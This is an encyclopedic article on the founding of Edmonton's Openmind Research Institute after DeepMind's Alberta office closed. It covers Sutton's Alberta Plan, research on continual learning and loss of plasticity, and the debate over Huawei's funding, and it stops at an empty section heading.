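# The founding of the Openmind Research Institute after DeepMind closed its Alberta office

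## DeepMind's Edmonton office, from its opening in 2017 to its closure in January 2023

The Openmind Research Institute is a Canadian nonprofit in Edmonton, Alberta, that supports basic research into how minds learn and places no intellectual property restrictions on the results. Three computer scientists, Richard Sutton, Joseph Modayil and Randy Goebel, founded it in 2023, after DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, closed its Edmonton office. Sutton and Modayil had both worked for DeepMind. Modayil, Openmind's president, told the podcast TalkRL in 2025 that donors fund the institute.

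### Why Edmonton

DeepMind came to Edmonton for reinforcement learning, a branch of AI. A dog that gets a treat each time it sits on command will sit more readily, even if nobody explains the command. A reinforcement learning program improves in much the same way. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and shifts its behaviour toward whatever brought more reward. Formally, it tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later is worth about a third as much.

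The program can start without information about how its surroundings work or where the rewards are. The computing society ACM, which gave Sutton and Andrew Barto the Turing Award for this work, traces the approach to the early 1980s, when Sutton was Barto's doctoral student (ACM, 2025).

The University of Alberta recruited Sutton from AT&T in the winter of 2003 (Snyder and Hemmadi, *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*, 2023). Funding for AI was scarce in the United States at the time, but Alberta was spending on it. The province and the university had set up a machine learning centre in 2002, which later became the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). According to Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton* (2017), the province had put more than $40 million into AI over 15 years. In 2017, the federal government picked Amii as one of three research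 hubs for its national AI strategy.

Few people elsewhere thought much of the subject. In *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*, Hemmadi (2025) reports that Marc Bellemare, who moved from Montreal in 2007 to do a doctorate, remembers its reputation as "the discipline that doesn't work". Sutton and his colleagues had a lab of about 30 people by then. Their graduates had trouble finding work in the field because universities offered only a handful of posts a year and Alberta's companies had little interest in AI.

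Some of them went to DeepMind, a small startup that had made Sutton its first adviser in 2010. Vlad Mnih, who had a master's degree from Alberta, led the team whose program learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. David Silver, whose doctorate Sutton had supervised, led the company's reinforcement learning work. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Silver had started working on Go as a student in Edmonton. He told Pascoe (2017), in *DeepMind is ready and set to GO*, that the head of the department had advised him to drop it as too difficult.

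### What the office did

DeepMind announced the office, its first outside the United Kingdom, in July 2017. Sutton led it with two other Alberta professors, Michael Bowling, who worked on poker-playing programs, and Patrick Pilarski, who worked on prosthetic limbs. All three kept their university posts. The other seven of the first ten employees were Adam White, a reinforcement learning researcher who was returning to Canada, and six researchers who had worked on DeepStack, a program that plays poker at a professional level.

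The office grew to 27 people and took up half a floor of Amii's building downtown. Some groups worked under Sutton on the foundations of reinforcement learning, and others worked under Bowling on programs that could master more kinds of games. Brian Tanner, a research developer there, told Hemmadi that London handled the big applications that needed enormous computing power, while Edmonton did earlier-stage research. Staff had more computing power than a university lab could provide, and more experienced colleagues. Sutton acknowledged that industry at its best is hard to beat, and said DeepMind never pressed him for commercial uses of his work.

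Modayil, an Edmonton native and a former postdoctoral researcher of Sutton's, was still at DeepMind in London in late 2017. By January 2022 he was working in the Edmonton office, where he co-wrote a study with eight others on how one learner's predictions can guide another. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis et al., 2022) describes a game in which a player gathers heat in the middle of a map and loses all of it if a cold wind strikes before the player reaches shelter. One program learned only to forecast the wind. Whenever its forecast crossed a fixed threshold, it sent a one-bit warning to a second program, which had to learn where to move. In another version, the second player was a person in a virtual reality headset, and the warning was a buzz in a hand controller. The forecasting program had no separate training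 phase and kept learning as the game ran.

Sutton's main interest was continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use. Most AI systems learn only in the laboratory. "We don't have learning systems; we have learned systems," he told The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, in 2021.

Another of Modayil's DeepMind projects showed that letting a standard system keep learning does not solve the problem. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested Rainbow, an Atari-playing program that Modayil had helped to design, on a rotating series of games. Rainbow played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, and its neural network was never reset. Some runs lasted 50 days. Rainbow did reasonably well on its first visit to a game, but on later visits to most games it learned more slowly and finished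 worse, until in some cases it stopped improving at all. It was losing its ability to learn. Forgetting alone could not explain the decline, because a program that forgot everything at each switch would have done better.

The researchers traced the trouble to the network's units. Each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. When a unit outputs zero, the connections that feed it receive no correction from it. As the program cycled through the games, more and more units output only zero, until fewer than 1 percent of those in the later layers were active. By the tenth visit to the game Alien, the network's connections were changing only 20 percent as much as on the first, even though its errors were large. In a program that played only Alien, the figure was 75 percent.

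To fix this, the researchers gave each unit two outputs, one for the incoming number and one for its negative, so that one of the two is almost always active. Rainbow then kept its ability to learn through visit after visit, but it still forgot each game while it was away and had to learn it again. The evidence is limited, because the researchers could run the main experiment only five times, and when they switched between variants of a single game, they found clear damage in one game out of three. Still, the results illustrate well the problem Sutton and Modayil thought the field was neglecting, since a program good enough to set records on single games broke down when it had to keep learning.

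### The closure

On Friday, January 20, 2023, Google told its staff that it would cut about 12,000 of its roughly 186,000 jobs worldwide. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said the company had hired for a different economy from the one it now faced, according to The Canadian Press' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind* (2023). Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, warned its employees to expect changes as well. Alex Kearney, a research scientist in Edmonton, read the news on the morning of her doctoral defence and had lost her job by the following Monday.

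Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* (2023) first reported the closure of the Edmonton office on Tuesday, January 24, citing an internal memo. DeepMind would offer the Edmonton engineers and researchers positions at its other offices and lay off the support staff, along with some support staff in the United Kingdom. *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province's AI sector* (Snyder, 2023) reported the same terms, citing Google Canada. The company would not say how many people the closure affected or when the office would close; the figure of 27 staff comes from later reporting. Several former employees told Hemmadi that DeepMind had handled the closure well.

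The only reason DeepMind gave for the closure was that Edmonton was the one site outside the United Kingdom that it ran itself, which made the office "far more resource-intensive to operate", according to its statement to Global News for *DeepMind confirms AI research office closing in Edmonton* (2023). The Montreal and Toronto offices, which stayed open, were in Google's own buildings. DeepMind gave staff the same explanation. The Edmonton office was indeed outside Google's buildings, in Amii's premises, but DeepMind published no figures to support its claim about cost.

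Outsiders suspected that the closure also had to do with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, two months earlier, and Google's managers, who saw a threat to the search business, had reportedly declared a "code red". The Edmonton office did not work on language models, and Snyder and Hemmadi suggested that this might partly explain why Alphabet thought it could do without the lab. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, told them it was "entirely possible" that Google and DeepMind wanted to concentrate on language models at the expense of other areas, but stressed that he was speculating from outside.

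The evidence for this second explanation is circumstantial. The timing and the office's research profile fit it, but no document or insider has described such a decision. The relocation offers count somewhat against it, because a company that had lost interest in reinforcement learning would have had less reason to keep the people who did it. The office was also not wholly cut off from language models. Tanner had drafted a proposal to test how much they might gain from reinforcement learning, a combination that the leading AI companies now use routinely, but the office closed before he could start. Both explanations could be true. Alphabet was looking for savings, Edmonton was an awkward site to run, and its work may have had fewer defenders that winter than a year earlier. On the available evidence, the building and the budget are the better-supported reasons, and the turn to language models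 is a plausible background to them.

### Sutton's view of it

Sutton's first public comment, on Twitter, attributed the loss to "the tech layoffs and looming recession". He wrote that he, Bowling and Pilarski would stay in Alberta, and that he would concentrate on the Alberta Plan, a research programme the three had published the previous August. *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind* (Snyder, 2023) carried his first interview about a week later. He said DeepMind's decision was "really worse for them than it is for us", and that the group was now free to choose its own direction, as it had not been at DeepMind. He was considering a small independent research body but had not decided whether it should be a nonprofit, an open-source research organisation or a company.

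In Unpublished's *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind but not* (2025), he declined to guess why DeepMind had closed the lab, but said the closure would move the company away from reinforcement learning and toward language models. He expected people to see that as a mistake in the long run.

By September 2025 Sutton was blunter, telling Hemmadi that he had been unable to persuade DeepMind's senior leaders to focus on systems that learn continually, and that careful, systematic science was hard to do there because the company was too busy chasing "the hype and the buzz". This seems to conflict with what he said in 2021, while DeepMind still employed him, when he described his work as basic research with a long horizon and said that both DeepMind and Alphabet saw it that way. Both statements could be true, since a company can tolerate research for years without making it a priority.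 But the account of the failed persuasion comes only from Sutton, who gave it after he had left and while he was raising money for an alternative.

### Where the staff went

Hemmadi found that almost all of the office's former staff were still in Edmonton in September 2025. Soon after the closure, Flying Fish Ventures, a Seattle fund with an Edmonton branch, held office hours at Amii for about a dozen of them. Kearney organised coffee-shop meetings where colleagues discussed what to do next.

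Kearney, Tanner and two other DeepMind Alberta colleagues started Artificial Agency in March 2023. It sells software that controls characters and events in video games. According to *Artificial Agency is ready to sell its AI tools* (Hemmadi, 2026), the company had raised US$16 million and employed 30 people full-time by June 2026. That made it larger than the DeepMind office had ever been.

Adam White and Alden Christianson, both from the DeepMind office, founded RL Core Technologies in October 2023 with Martha White, a University of Alberta professor, to run industrial plants such as water treatment works using reinforcement learning. It had raised US$5.79 million by September 2025. The company has since released RLTune, which adjusts chemical dosing, pumping and aeration while a plant is running and keeps learning from the results. Martha White was chief executive in 2025 and is now chief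 technology officer under Ganesh Rao. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* also lists Rao as a co-founder.

Sony AI, Sony's research arm, hired several of the others and formed a small Alberta group around them. Amii and the university also took on some. A week after news of the closure, the two institutions had announced $30 million to recruit 20 new professors, though for applied work in areas such as energy and food security.

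None of these employers had continual learning as its main scientific purpose. RL Core came closest in method, but it has to satisfy customers and repay investors. Sutton and Modayil founded Openmind so that researchers could work on the basic problem for years without having to sell anything.

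## The Alberta Plan and the mission the founders stated

Openmind took its research programme from *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, which Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski released in August 2022, five months before DeepMind closed the Edmonton office, and revised that October. They laid out work for the next five to ten years and wrote that they sought basic understanding, not immediate applications. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* dates the plan to March 2023, which may refer to a later revision. In a talk in the summer of 2022, Sutton called understanding intelligence "a grand scientific prize that may soon be within reach" and the plan "a direct run" at it, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022).

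### A small learner in a big world

The plan concerns agents, programs that act to earn reward, in a world vastly more complex than they are. A delivery robot, for example, cannot store every pavement in every season, so it does best to learn the streets it is using now and relearn them when snow falls. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed later named this idea the big world hypothesis. It does not hold everywhere. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that most deployed systems should keep learning, but concedes that a checkers program gains nothing from doing so because researchers have already solved the game.

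The agent receives an observation and a reward at each moment and sends back an action. It has no labelled examples, no access to the world's inner workings and no training phase. If it learns, plans or invents new concepts, it does so at every time step. Sutton and colleagues call this rule temporal uniformity and admit it is partly a discipline they impose on themselves. They favour methods that improve as computers get faster, and they take thinking time into account because a decent action can be better than an excellent one that takes longer to choose. They also give special attention to worlds that contain other agents, including people.

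The Alberta Plan's basic agent has four parts. Perception condenses everything the agent has sensed into a state, a running summary of its situation. Reactive policies turn that state into an action. Value functions estimate how much reward will follow. A transition model predicts what state and reward an action will lead to. The agent plans in the background by using this model to simulate actions, scoring the results with its value functions and adjusting its policies. When a robot hits a patch of ice, for example, its policy slows it at once, and planning may find a way round a few seconds later. The Alberta Plan calls perception the least understood of the four parts, because nobody knows how an agent should learn its own summary of the past.

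### The twelve steps

Steps 1 and 2 deal with features, the quantities a learner bases its predictions on. In step 1 the features are fixed, and the learner works out which ones matter. In step 2 it builds new features by combining existing ones. It can keep only a limited number, so it must also decide which to discard.

Steps 3 to 6 move to a continuous stream of experience, where each moment leads to the next. The learner first predicts many kinds of signals, not only reward, and then chooses actions. Steps 5 and 6 replace the discounted sum of rewards with the average reward per time step, which suits an agent that runs without episodes or restarts.

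Steps 7 to 9 add planning. Step 8 produces the first complete prototype, which imagines only one time step ahead. The Alberta Plan expects this prototype to be weak. Step 9 is about which imagined situations the agent should consider first, because a poor order wastes most of the effort.

In step 10 the agent learns to plan over longer periods. It picks its most useful features and makes reaching each one a subtask. For each subtask it learns an option, which is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. It then learns what each option leads to and uses that knowledge to plan. For example, a robot that found doorways useful would learn how to reach them and could then plan from door to door instead of one wheel turn at a time. In step 11, the Oak architecture, the agent also continually removes options that never help it plan, along with their subtasks, and tries new features in their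 place.

Step 12 uses such an agent to help another agent, possibly a person, make better decisions. The Alberta Plan's early example is a set of signalling experiments like the cold wind experiment, and Modayil was again among the researchers.

The Alberta Plan puts the hard problems first, each in the simplest setting where it arises. Its authors write that "all research plans are suspect and provisional." They expect researchers to depart from the order often, and they describe the last steps as the vaguest.

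### A separate step size for each input

In Step 1 of the plan, the learner multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to make a prediction. When the prediction is wrong, the learner changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a step size. An expert usually picks one step size for all the weights, but the plan calls for the learner to set a separate one for each input.

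It leaves the method open but lists several candidates. The one that Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced has the name IDBD. Lightly rearranged from the version that Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give, its rules for input i are:

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(θ · δ · xᵢ · hᵢ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ · δ · xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ · (1 − αᵢ · xᵢ²) + αᵢ · δ · xᵢ

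Here x is the input, w its weight, α its step size and δ the error (the target minus the prediction). θ controls how fast step sizes change. The trace h is a fading memory of recent changes to the weight, and the bracket in the last line never goes below zero. A weight's step size grows when the current error moves the weight in the same direction as recent changes, since the earlier steps were evidently too short. The step size shrinks when the changes keep reversing direction, because the weight is then responding to noise.

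Suppose the target is always ten times the first input, and the second input is irrelevant. Both weights and both traces start at 0, both step sizes start at 0.1, and θ is 0.01.

| Round | Inputs | Target | Prediction | Error | Step size, useful input | Step size, useless input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.1105 | 0.0905 |
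| 3 | −1, −1 | −10 | −2.20 | −7.80 | 0.1291 | 0.0905 |
| 4 | −1, 1 | −10 | −2.31 | −7.69 | 0.1595 | 0.0857 |

In round 1 both weights rise to 1, because the learner cannot yet distinguish the inputs. In round 2 the error raises the useful weight again and lowers the useless one, so their step sizes start to differ. The useless input's step size hardly changes in round 3, because the two opposite changes to its weight have almost cancelled out in the trace, and it falls again in round 4. By then the useful weight is 4.34, compared with 3.6 if both step sizes had stayed at 0.1.

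The advantage grows when the target keeps changing. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) used a task with 20 inputs, only five of which mattered, and reversed the effect of one of those five every 20 steps. Over 200,000 steps, the average squared error was 3.63 with a single step size and 1.49 with IDBD. The task's designers meant it to show the value of separate step sizes, so it favors IDBD. Degris and colleagues found that on a nearly identical task, Adam, a standard way of adjusting step sizes in deep learning, did slightly worse than a single fixed step size.

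Sutton and his fellow researchers also found a serious weakness in IDBD. When they varied the size of the target weights from 0.1 to 10, the best value of θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. The plan was meant to spare experts from tuning the step size, but with IDBD they have to tune θ instead, which is more sensitive. The researchers left the use of IDBD in deep neural networks as an open problem.

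### Evidence that networks stop learning

The plan assumes that today's deep learning methods cannot cope with a lifetime of change. The Atari study that Modayil co-wrote at DeepMind supports this, since Rainbow learned less and less well as it cycled through games. Abbas and colleagues also tested whether their schedule caused the decline. It occurred with both five and ten games, and with visits to each game of 10, 20 and 50 million frames, though it was milder with the shortest visits. DQN, the simpler program on which Rainbow builds, also declined.

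Their repair, which gave each unit two outputs, also worked in a version with about half as many connections, so extra size does not explain why it worked. It brought no clear benefit when a program learned a single game from scratch, which suggests that it fixes damage specific to switching games. But the repaired program still forgot, and in three of five games it fell further and further behind a program that had played that game without interruption.

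Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, ran much larger tests in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They gave image-recognition networks thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In another test, a standard program learned to make a simulated ant walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed on every attempt, even though the ant and the floor had not changed.

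Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at every step. They concluded that lasting learning needs such a random ingredient. Their results are less clear-cut, because a simple penalty on large weights also kept the image networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks. With the ant, the penalty helped less, and the random resets needed a small penalty to work reliably.

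Two papers from 2026 complicate this picture. In *Forager*, a test world for continual learning, DQN showed no severe loss of its ability to learn when it used layer normalization, a common technique that keeps signals in a network at a steady scale. PPO, another standard program, did lose this ability, but a penalty for drifting far from the starting weights eliminated the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* points out that most tests switch tasks abruptly, and that smoother transitions reduce the damage. But abrupt switches cannot be the only cause, because the ant failed on an unchanging floor.

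Language models can also lose the ability to learn. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) covers models of 5 million to 314 million parameters trained on text in a series of languages. Larger models lost the ability later, but the delay grew more slowly than their size, and the loss also appeared when the mix of languages stayed constant. Commercial models are far larger, so these results may not hold for them. Together, the experiments support the plan's claim that ordinary training gradually makes networks worse at learning. They are weaker evidence that the solution has to be a new kind of agent, because several fixes work well and take little compute. None of these fixes solves the harder problem of networks forgetting what they learned earlier.

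### What the founders said Openmind was for

Sutton put the purpose in one sentence in June 2023. Golob (2023), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, quotes him as saying that it was "to understand intelligence well enough to create it with technology". The website of the Openmind Research Institute has nearly the same aim, "Understanding minds well enough to build some", and adds that humanity should come to understand itself better along the way. It defines a mind as a computation that pursues goals and adapts in an open and uncertain world, a definition that would cover animals and machines as well as people. It lists five questions:

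- How can a mind form out of computation that interacts with an unending stream of data?
- How can it learn in real time from what it senses and does?
- How can it change its own internal architecture efficiently?
- How can it reason well where humans have no prior knowledge?
- How can synthetic and human minds live and work together?

The plan's steps relate directly to the first three. Step 12 partly covers the last one, but only by making a partner more capable. The plan has no step for the much larger question of how people and independent artificial minds should share a society.

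The founders did not bind themselves to the twelve steps. The website calls the plan a starting point from which "undoubtedly our research path will deviate" as new evidence comes in. The Alberta Plan is similarly cautious, but this flexibility makes it hard to judge Openmind by the plan, since a skipped step could mean failure or a better idea.

### Tool AI, Agent AI and the objections

On May 26, 2023, Sutton closed Amii's Upper Bound conference with a speech that divided AI into tool AI and agent AI. Tool AI, such as ChatGPT and the protein-structure system AlphaFold, is "powerful when used by a person", he said, but not by itself. He wanted Openmind to build agent AI, which learns from experience and overcomes obstacles on its own. He compared it to a child that comes from humanity and may one day teach its parents something fundamental.

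Taproot Edmonton reports that Sutton considered fears of human extinction unfounded. He rejected the common fear that tools will turn into agents by themselves: "Tool AI is not Agent AI, and can't become it." He added that this "doesn't happen by chance, it takes a lot of work". He said the future would bring good and bad things, but mostly good ones. The Alberta Plan also acknowledges that every powerful technology can be abused, but expects more far-sighted intelligence to be good for the world overall.

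Language models now work as agents. Developers give a model a goal and let it run programs and search for information. They feed the results back and have it choose the next action, sometimes for hours. Sutton was right that this would take work, but if he meant that a language model could never be the core of a system that pursues goals in the world, he was wrong.

A narrower claim about learning still holds. Most of these agents run on weights that their makers froze before release, so they can take notes on an experience but do not learn from it as the plan requires. This is starting to change. Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers more than 400 million times a day. Its makers retrain it on users' reactions and release a new version every hour and a half to two hours. After they adopted this method, the system made 21 percent fewer suggestions and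 users accepted 28 percent more of them. Cursor Tab therefore improves through experience, though it still learns in batches and not at every moment.

Language models also weaken the plan's case for giving low priority to methods that rely on human help. Sutton and colleagues wrote that such methods "typically do not scale" with computing power, but language models learn from text that people wrote and have improved greatly with more computing power.

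Sutton has not changed his position. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises a 2026 podcast in which he discussed the matter with Javed, now his co-founder at a venture named Oak Lab. Sutton estimated that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two also called synthetic data, which machines generate for training, "a big mistake". They think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Sutton would drop the term "continual learning" because "all learning is continual".

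The reply about the big world is serious, because more training before release cannot prepare a system for everything it will meet afterwards. The figure of a quarter is harder to assess because there is no accepted scale for intelligence. Sutton also said that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments do not establish that. Dohare and colleagues treated forgetting as a separate problem, and in one of their main tests they kept training on the old material so that forgetting would not affect the results.

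Sutton's case is weaker on extinction than on learning. Capable people, including Sutton, are trying to build agents on purpose, so it is little comfort that tools do not turn into agents by chance. The comparison with children also leaves out that children share their parents' biology and grow up among people, whereas the plan's agent maximises a number. If that number poorly reflects what its designers want, a more capable agent may do more harm.

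An agent that never stops learning can correct mistakes that a frozen system would repeat, but it is also harder to trust because it can drift away from the behaviour its makers tested. When the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching system in 2021 that kept learning while in use, its engineers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive trials before using it everywhere. Lyft's system only paired drivers with riders, whereas the Alberta Plan's agent would choose its own subtasks and rebuild its own concepts, and would keep doing so after any trial had ended.

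## Setting up the institute, May to November 2023

Sutton first announced the institute publicly in his speech at Upper Bound on May 26, 2023. He called it OpenMind Research and described a network of donor-funded researchers whose results anyone could use. It would build on the work of DeepMind Alberta. Taproot Edmonton reported that two former colleagues from that office, Modayil and Melanie Marvin, had committed to the project, and that Sutton was looking for donors in Alberta and beyond.

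### From the speech to the retreat

By mid-June the institute had a team of three. Marvin ran operations, Modayil was the research scientist, and Sutton was still the public face. At a Toronto event of the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for startups, Sutton told Golob that the institute would officially launch in October.

Openmind started later than planned. On September 26, Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’*, an article mainly about Sutton's new post at the startup Keen Technologies, gave the start date only as "this fall". Openmind began work on Friday, November 24, with a weekend retreat in Banff, in the Rocky Mountains. None of the reports explains the delay.

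Nearly everything known about the launch comes from one Globe and Mail article published that day. China Watch Canada's *Prominent AI researcher launches new Alberta lab with funding from Huawei* (2023) is a blog's copy of that article with altered wording, so it is more useful for its facts than for its phrasing. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, and Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding* also summarise the Globe's article, so they confirm that the copy has the main points right but are not independent evidence for them.

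Accounts of when Openmind began differ because they refer to different events. Snyder traced the plan to Sutton's departure from DeepMind, when Sutton was still undecided about its form. Golob called the nonprofit "newly formed" in June, but Snyder still wrote about it in the future tense in September. The Peak placed the announcement in the summer. Most likely, Sutton had the idea in the winter, had a name and two colleagues by May, and opened the institute in November. The founders may have completed the legal paperwork at any time from the spring onward.

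### Founders, board and legal form

The lists of founders differ too. The Openmind Research Institute names Modayil, Sutton and Randy Goebel, a computing science professor at the University of Alberta. Its list omits Marvin, and the reports from May and June do not mention Goebel. The lists probably differ because the early reports named the people then doing the work, while the institute's list matches its first board. It is not known when Goebel joined. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton* calls Sutton "a founder", and Amii's *Richard S. Sutton* lists him as "Founder" without mentioning anyone else, but both are profiles of Sutton alone and neither contradicts the institute's list.

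Openmind describes itself as a nonprofit incorporated in Canada. It does not say when or under which law it incorporated, and it does not claim to be a registered charity. McMaster University Library's *Corporations Canada* explains that a Canadian organisation can be a registered charity or a nonprofit but not both, and the federal government keeps a separate public list of each. Web searches turn up no entry for Openmind in either list, but this is weak evidence because users have to query the lists directly, and a nonprofit incorporated under Alberta law would not be in the federal corporate register.

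A registered charity can give its donors tax receipts and must file a public annual return. If Openmind is an ordinary nonprofit, its donors have less to gain from giving and outsiders have less chance of seeing its accounts.

### Choosing researchers and sharing results

The founders based the institute in Edmonton and made Modayil research director. They left the choice of researchers to a committee that included Bowling and Pilarski, Sutton's co-authors on the Alberta Plan. It is unclear from the surviving wording whether Sutton was also a member. According to a backgrounder Sutton gave the Globe, Openmind would set its research programme independently of its funders.

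Openmind was separate from Sutton's post at the university, although two of its three board members were professors there, as were Bowling and Pilarski. Sutton suggested that donors who disliked the source of Openmind's funds could give to the university's reinforcement learning laboratory instead.

The institute promised to publish all its results, for example as papers and open-source code, and to place no intellectual property restrictions on them. The founders wanted other people to be able to check the work and add to it. Under this policy, a company could use an Openmind algorithm in a product without asking or paying, and a donor could not buy exclusive rights to anything the researchers found. The policy became central to the argument over the institute's first big gift.

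### Huawei's $4.8 million

Huawei Canada, part of the Chinese telecommunications company, funded the institute with $4.8 million. That was about a sixth of what Amii and the university had set aside that winter for new professors, and a large sum for an institute that had started with three people. The 2023 reports contain no mention of another donor or of how many years the money was to last. Huawei did not respond to the Globe's request for comment.

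Canada had banned Huawei's equipment from its 5G mobile networks the year before, saying the Chinese government could use the company for spying, which Huawei has long denied. Research fell under separate, looser rules. In 2021 the federal government issued its National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships and began to restrict funding for projects between publicly funded universities and organisations tied to countries it considered security risks, including China. Alberta adopted similar limits for sensitive research.

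Academica describes Huawei as "restricted from working with Canadian universities", but the restriction was not a ban. Some universities ended their partnerships with Huawei in 2023 and others kept theirs, according to The Peak. Four days before Openmind opened, a member of Parliament complained to a minister that the guidelines had "resulted in ongoing collaboration between universities and Huawei", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca (2023).

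The limits did not apply to Openmind because they governed the use of public money at universities. Openmind was a private nonprofit funded by donations, and there is no sign that it had asked for a federal grant. The rules also did not stop Huawei from dealing with individual researchers. A professor who wanted federal money for a joint project with Huawei would have had to take the guidelines into account, but could sit on Openmind's board without doing so.

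### Hinton's objections

Jim Hinton, a patent lawyer in Waterloo, Ontario, and a senior fellow at the think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, had already pressed the House of Commons science committee about Huawei's university deals. "We need to know who is working with Canadian research institutions," he told the committee, as the Western Standard reported. Sutton disclosed both Openmind's donor and the amount, which met that demand at least in part.

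But Hinton did not think disclosure was enough. He argued that a funder has power over an institute even when the gift comes with almost no conditions. Sutton replied that Huawei had rather surprised him by not seeking any control, and that Openmind would refuse further money if the company ever tried to influence the research.

This is a good answer to an open demand but a weaker one to unspoken pressure, because an institute with one known donor has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Benjamin Fung, a professor at McGill University, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research that a company can begin with generous offers and make unreasonable requests only after a professor has come to rely on the money. His account, which concerned Chinese funding in general, appears in the committee's report *The Security of Research Partnerships Between Canadian Universities, Research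 Institutions and Entities*. No report from 2023 describes Huawei making any such request of Openmind. The best protection would have been a second large donor, and Sutton said he was open to more funding.

Openmind's rules kept Huawei further from decisions than the University of Waterloo does at its joint laboratory with the company. Huawei researchers sit on the committees that evaluate the laboratory's projects, though the university has the majority. An article in Policy Options defends the laboratory by arguing that "there may be nothing to steal", because its software, data, methods and more than 135 publications are public. The argument applies at least as well to Openmind, whose only known selection committee members were Alberta professors.

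Hinton was more worried about who would profit from open research than about theft. He thought a multinational such as Huawei could make more money from it than Canadian companies could, because they have a poor record of protecting their ideas and profiting from them. He added that Canadian governments review foreign deals for physical assets such as mines to make sure the country benefits, but do not understand how to do the same for intellectual property.

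Sutton rejected the premise. In his view, emphasizing ownership slows research and diverts time and money to lawyers, and intellectual property has not worked in computing.

Alberta's history partly supports both Hinton and Sutton. DeepMind owed part of its fame to graduates of a programme that the province had helped to fund, which is close to what Hinton feared. Stronger patents might not have prevented this, because DeepMind mainly took people from Edmonton. Some of them started companies in the city after the closure, which is the sort of benefit Sutton expected from open research.

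Huawei might also gain access to Openmind's researchers. Openmind's backgrounder said that they would be natural founders of startups and might commercialise their work outside the nonprofit. They would have no legal duty to work with donors, but Openmind's founders thought some probably would, because the researchers and donors would by then know and trust each other and have similar views. Hinton made much the same point about Huawei as a criticism, but the founders seem to have regarded it as a selling point, and it may well have been one for donors who could not expect patents in return.

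The gift looks less like pure charity if it gave donors access to the researchers. Anyone can read an open paper, but someone who knows which of its ideas are worth pursuing and can contact its author has an advantage over other readers. The size of that advantage would depend on how much contact donors had with the researchers, which the founders' published rules did not cover.

### McCuaig-Johnston and the security argument

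Margaret McCuaig-Johnston, a senior fellow at the University of Ottawa's Institute of Science, Society and Policy, objected on national security grounds. She said companies linked to the Chinese military would look for ways around the federal rules, such as paying researchers outside universities, and that Huawei appeared to be doing this with Openmind.

Her 2023 testimony to the science committee gives the background to that view. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she said Chinese companies had offered Canadian researchers large sums on condition that the contract stay secret. She also said that Amii, where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, appeared on a Hong Kong laboratory's website as a partner of the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime. The Alberta side, she said, had removed the information from its own site. She accused Huawei, among other companies, of working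 with the Chinese military.

Sutton answered that the arrangement was good for both sides. The Peak quotes him as hoping it would be "an example of how things could be really good". He called the interaction with China "really productive, really valuable" for open AI research in Canada. He had dealt with Huawei for years and conceded that the arrangement might not last.

Unlike in the cases McCuaig-Johnston had described to the committee, Openmind's founders announced the money themselves. Her point about the rules is harder to dismiss, because whatever Huawei intended, its gift let a group made up largely of university professors direct AI research without the checks that a federally funded university project would have faced. In his reply about productive collaboration, Sutton did not address the lack of checks or military use.

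One could say in his defence that Openmind was doing basic research, years from any weapon, but Anna Puglisi, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the committee that China now "targets earlier and earlier in the development cycle", including basic research. It is still hard to say what danger the donation added, because the Chinese military can read a published algorithm whether or not Huawei paid for it. The money could affect how much of this research took place and which company got to know the researchers. If the work has military value, the more basic objection is to publishing it, and that would apply equally to research funded by a Canadian bank.

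### The motion in Parliament

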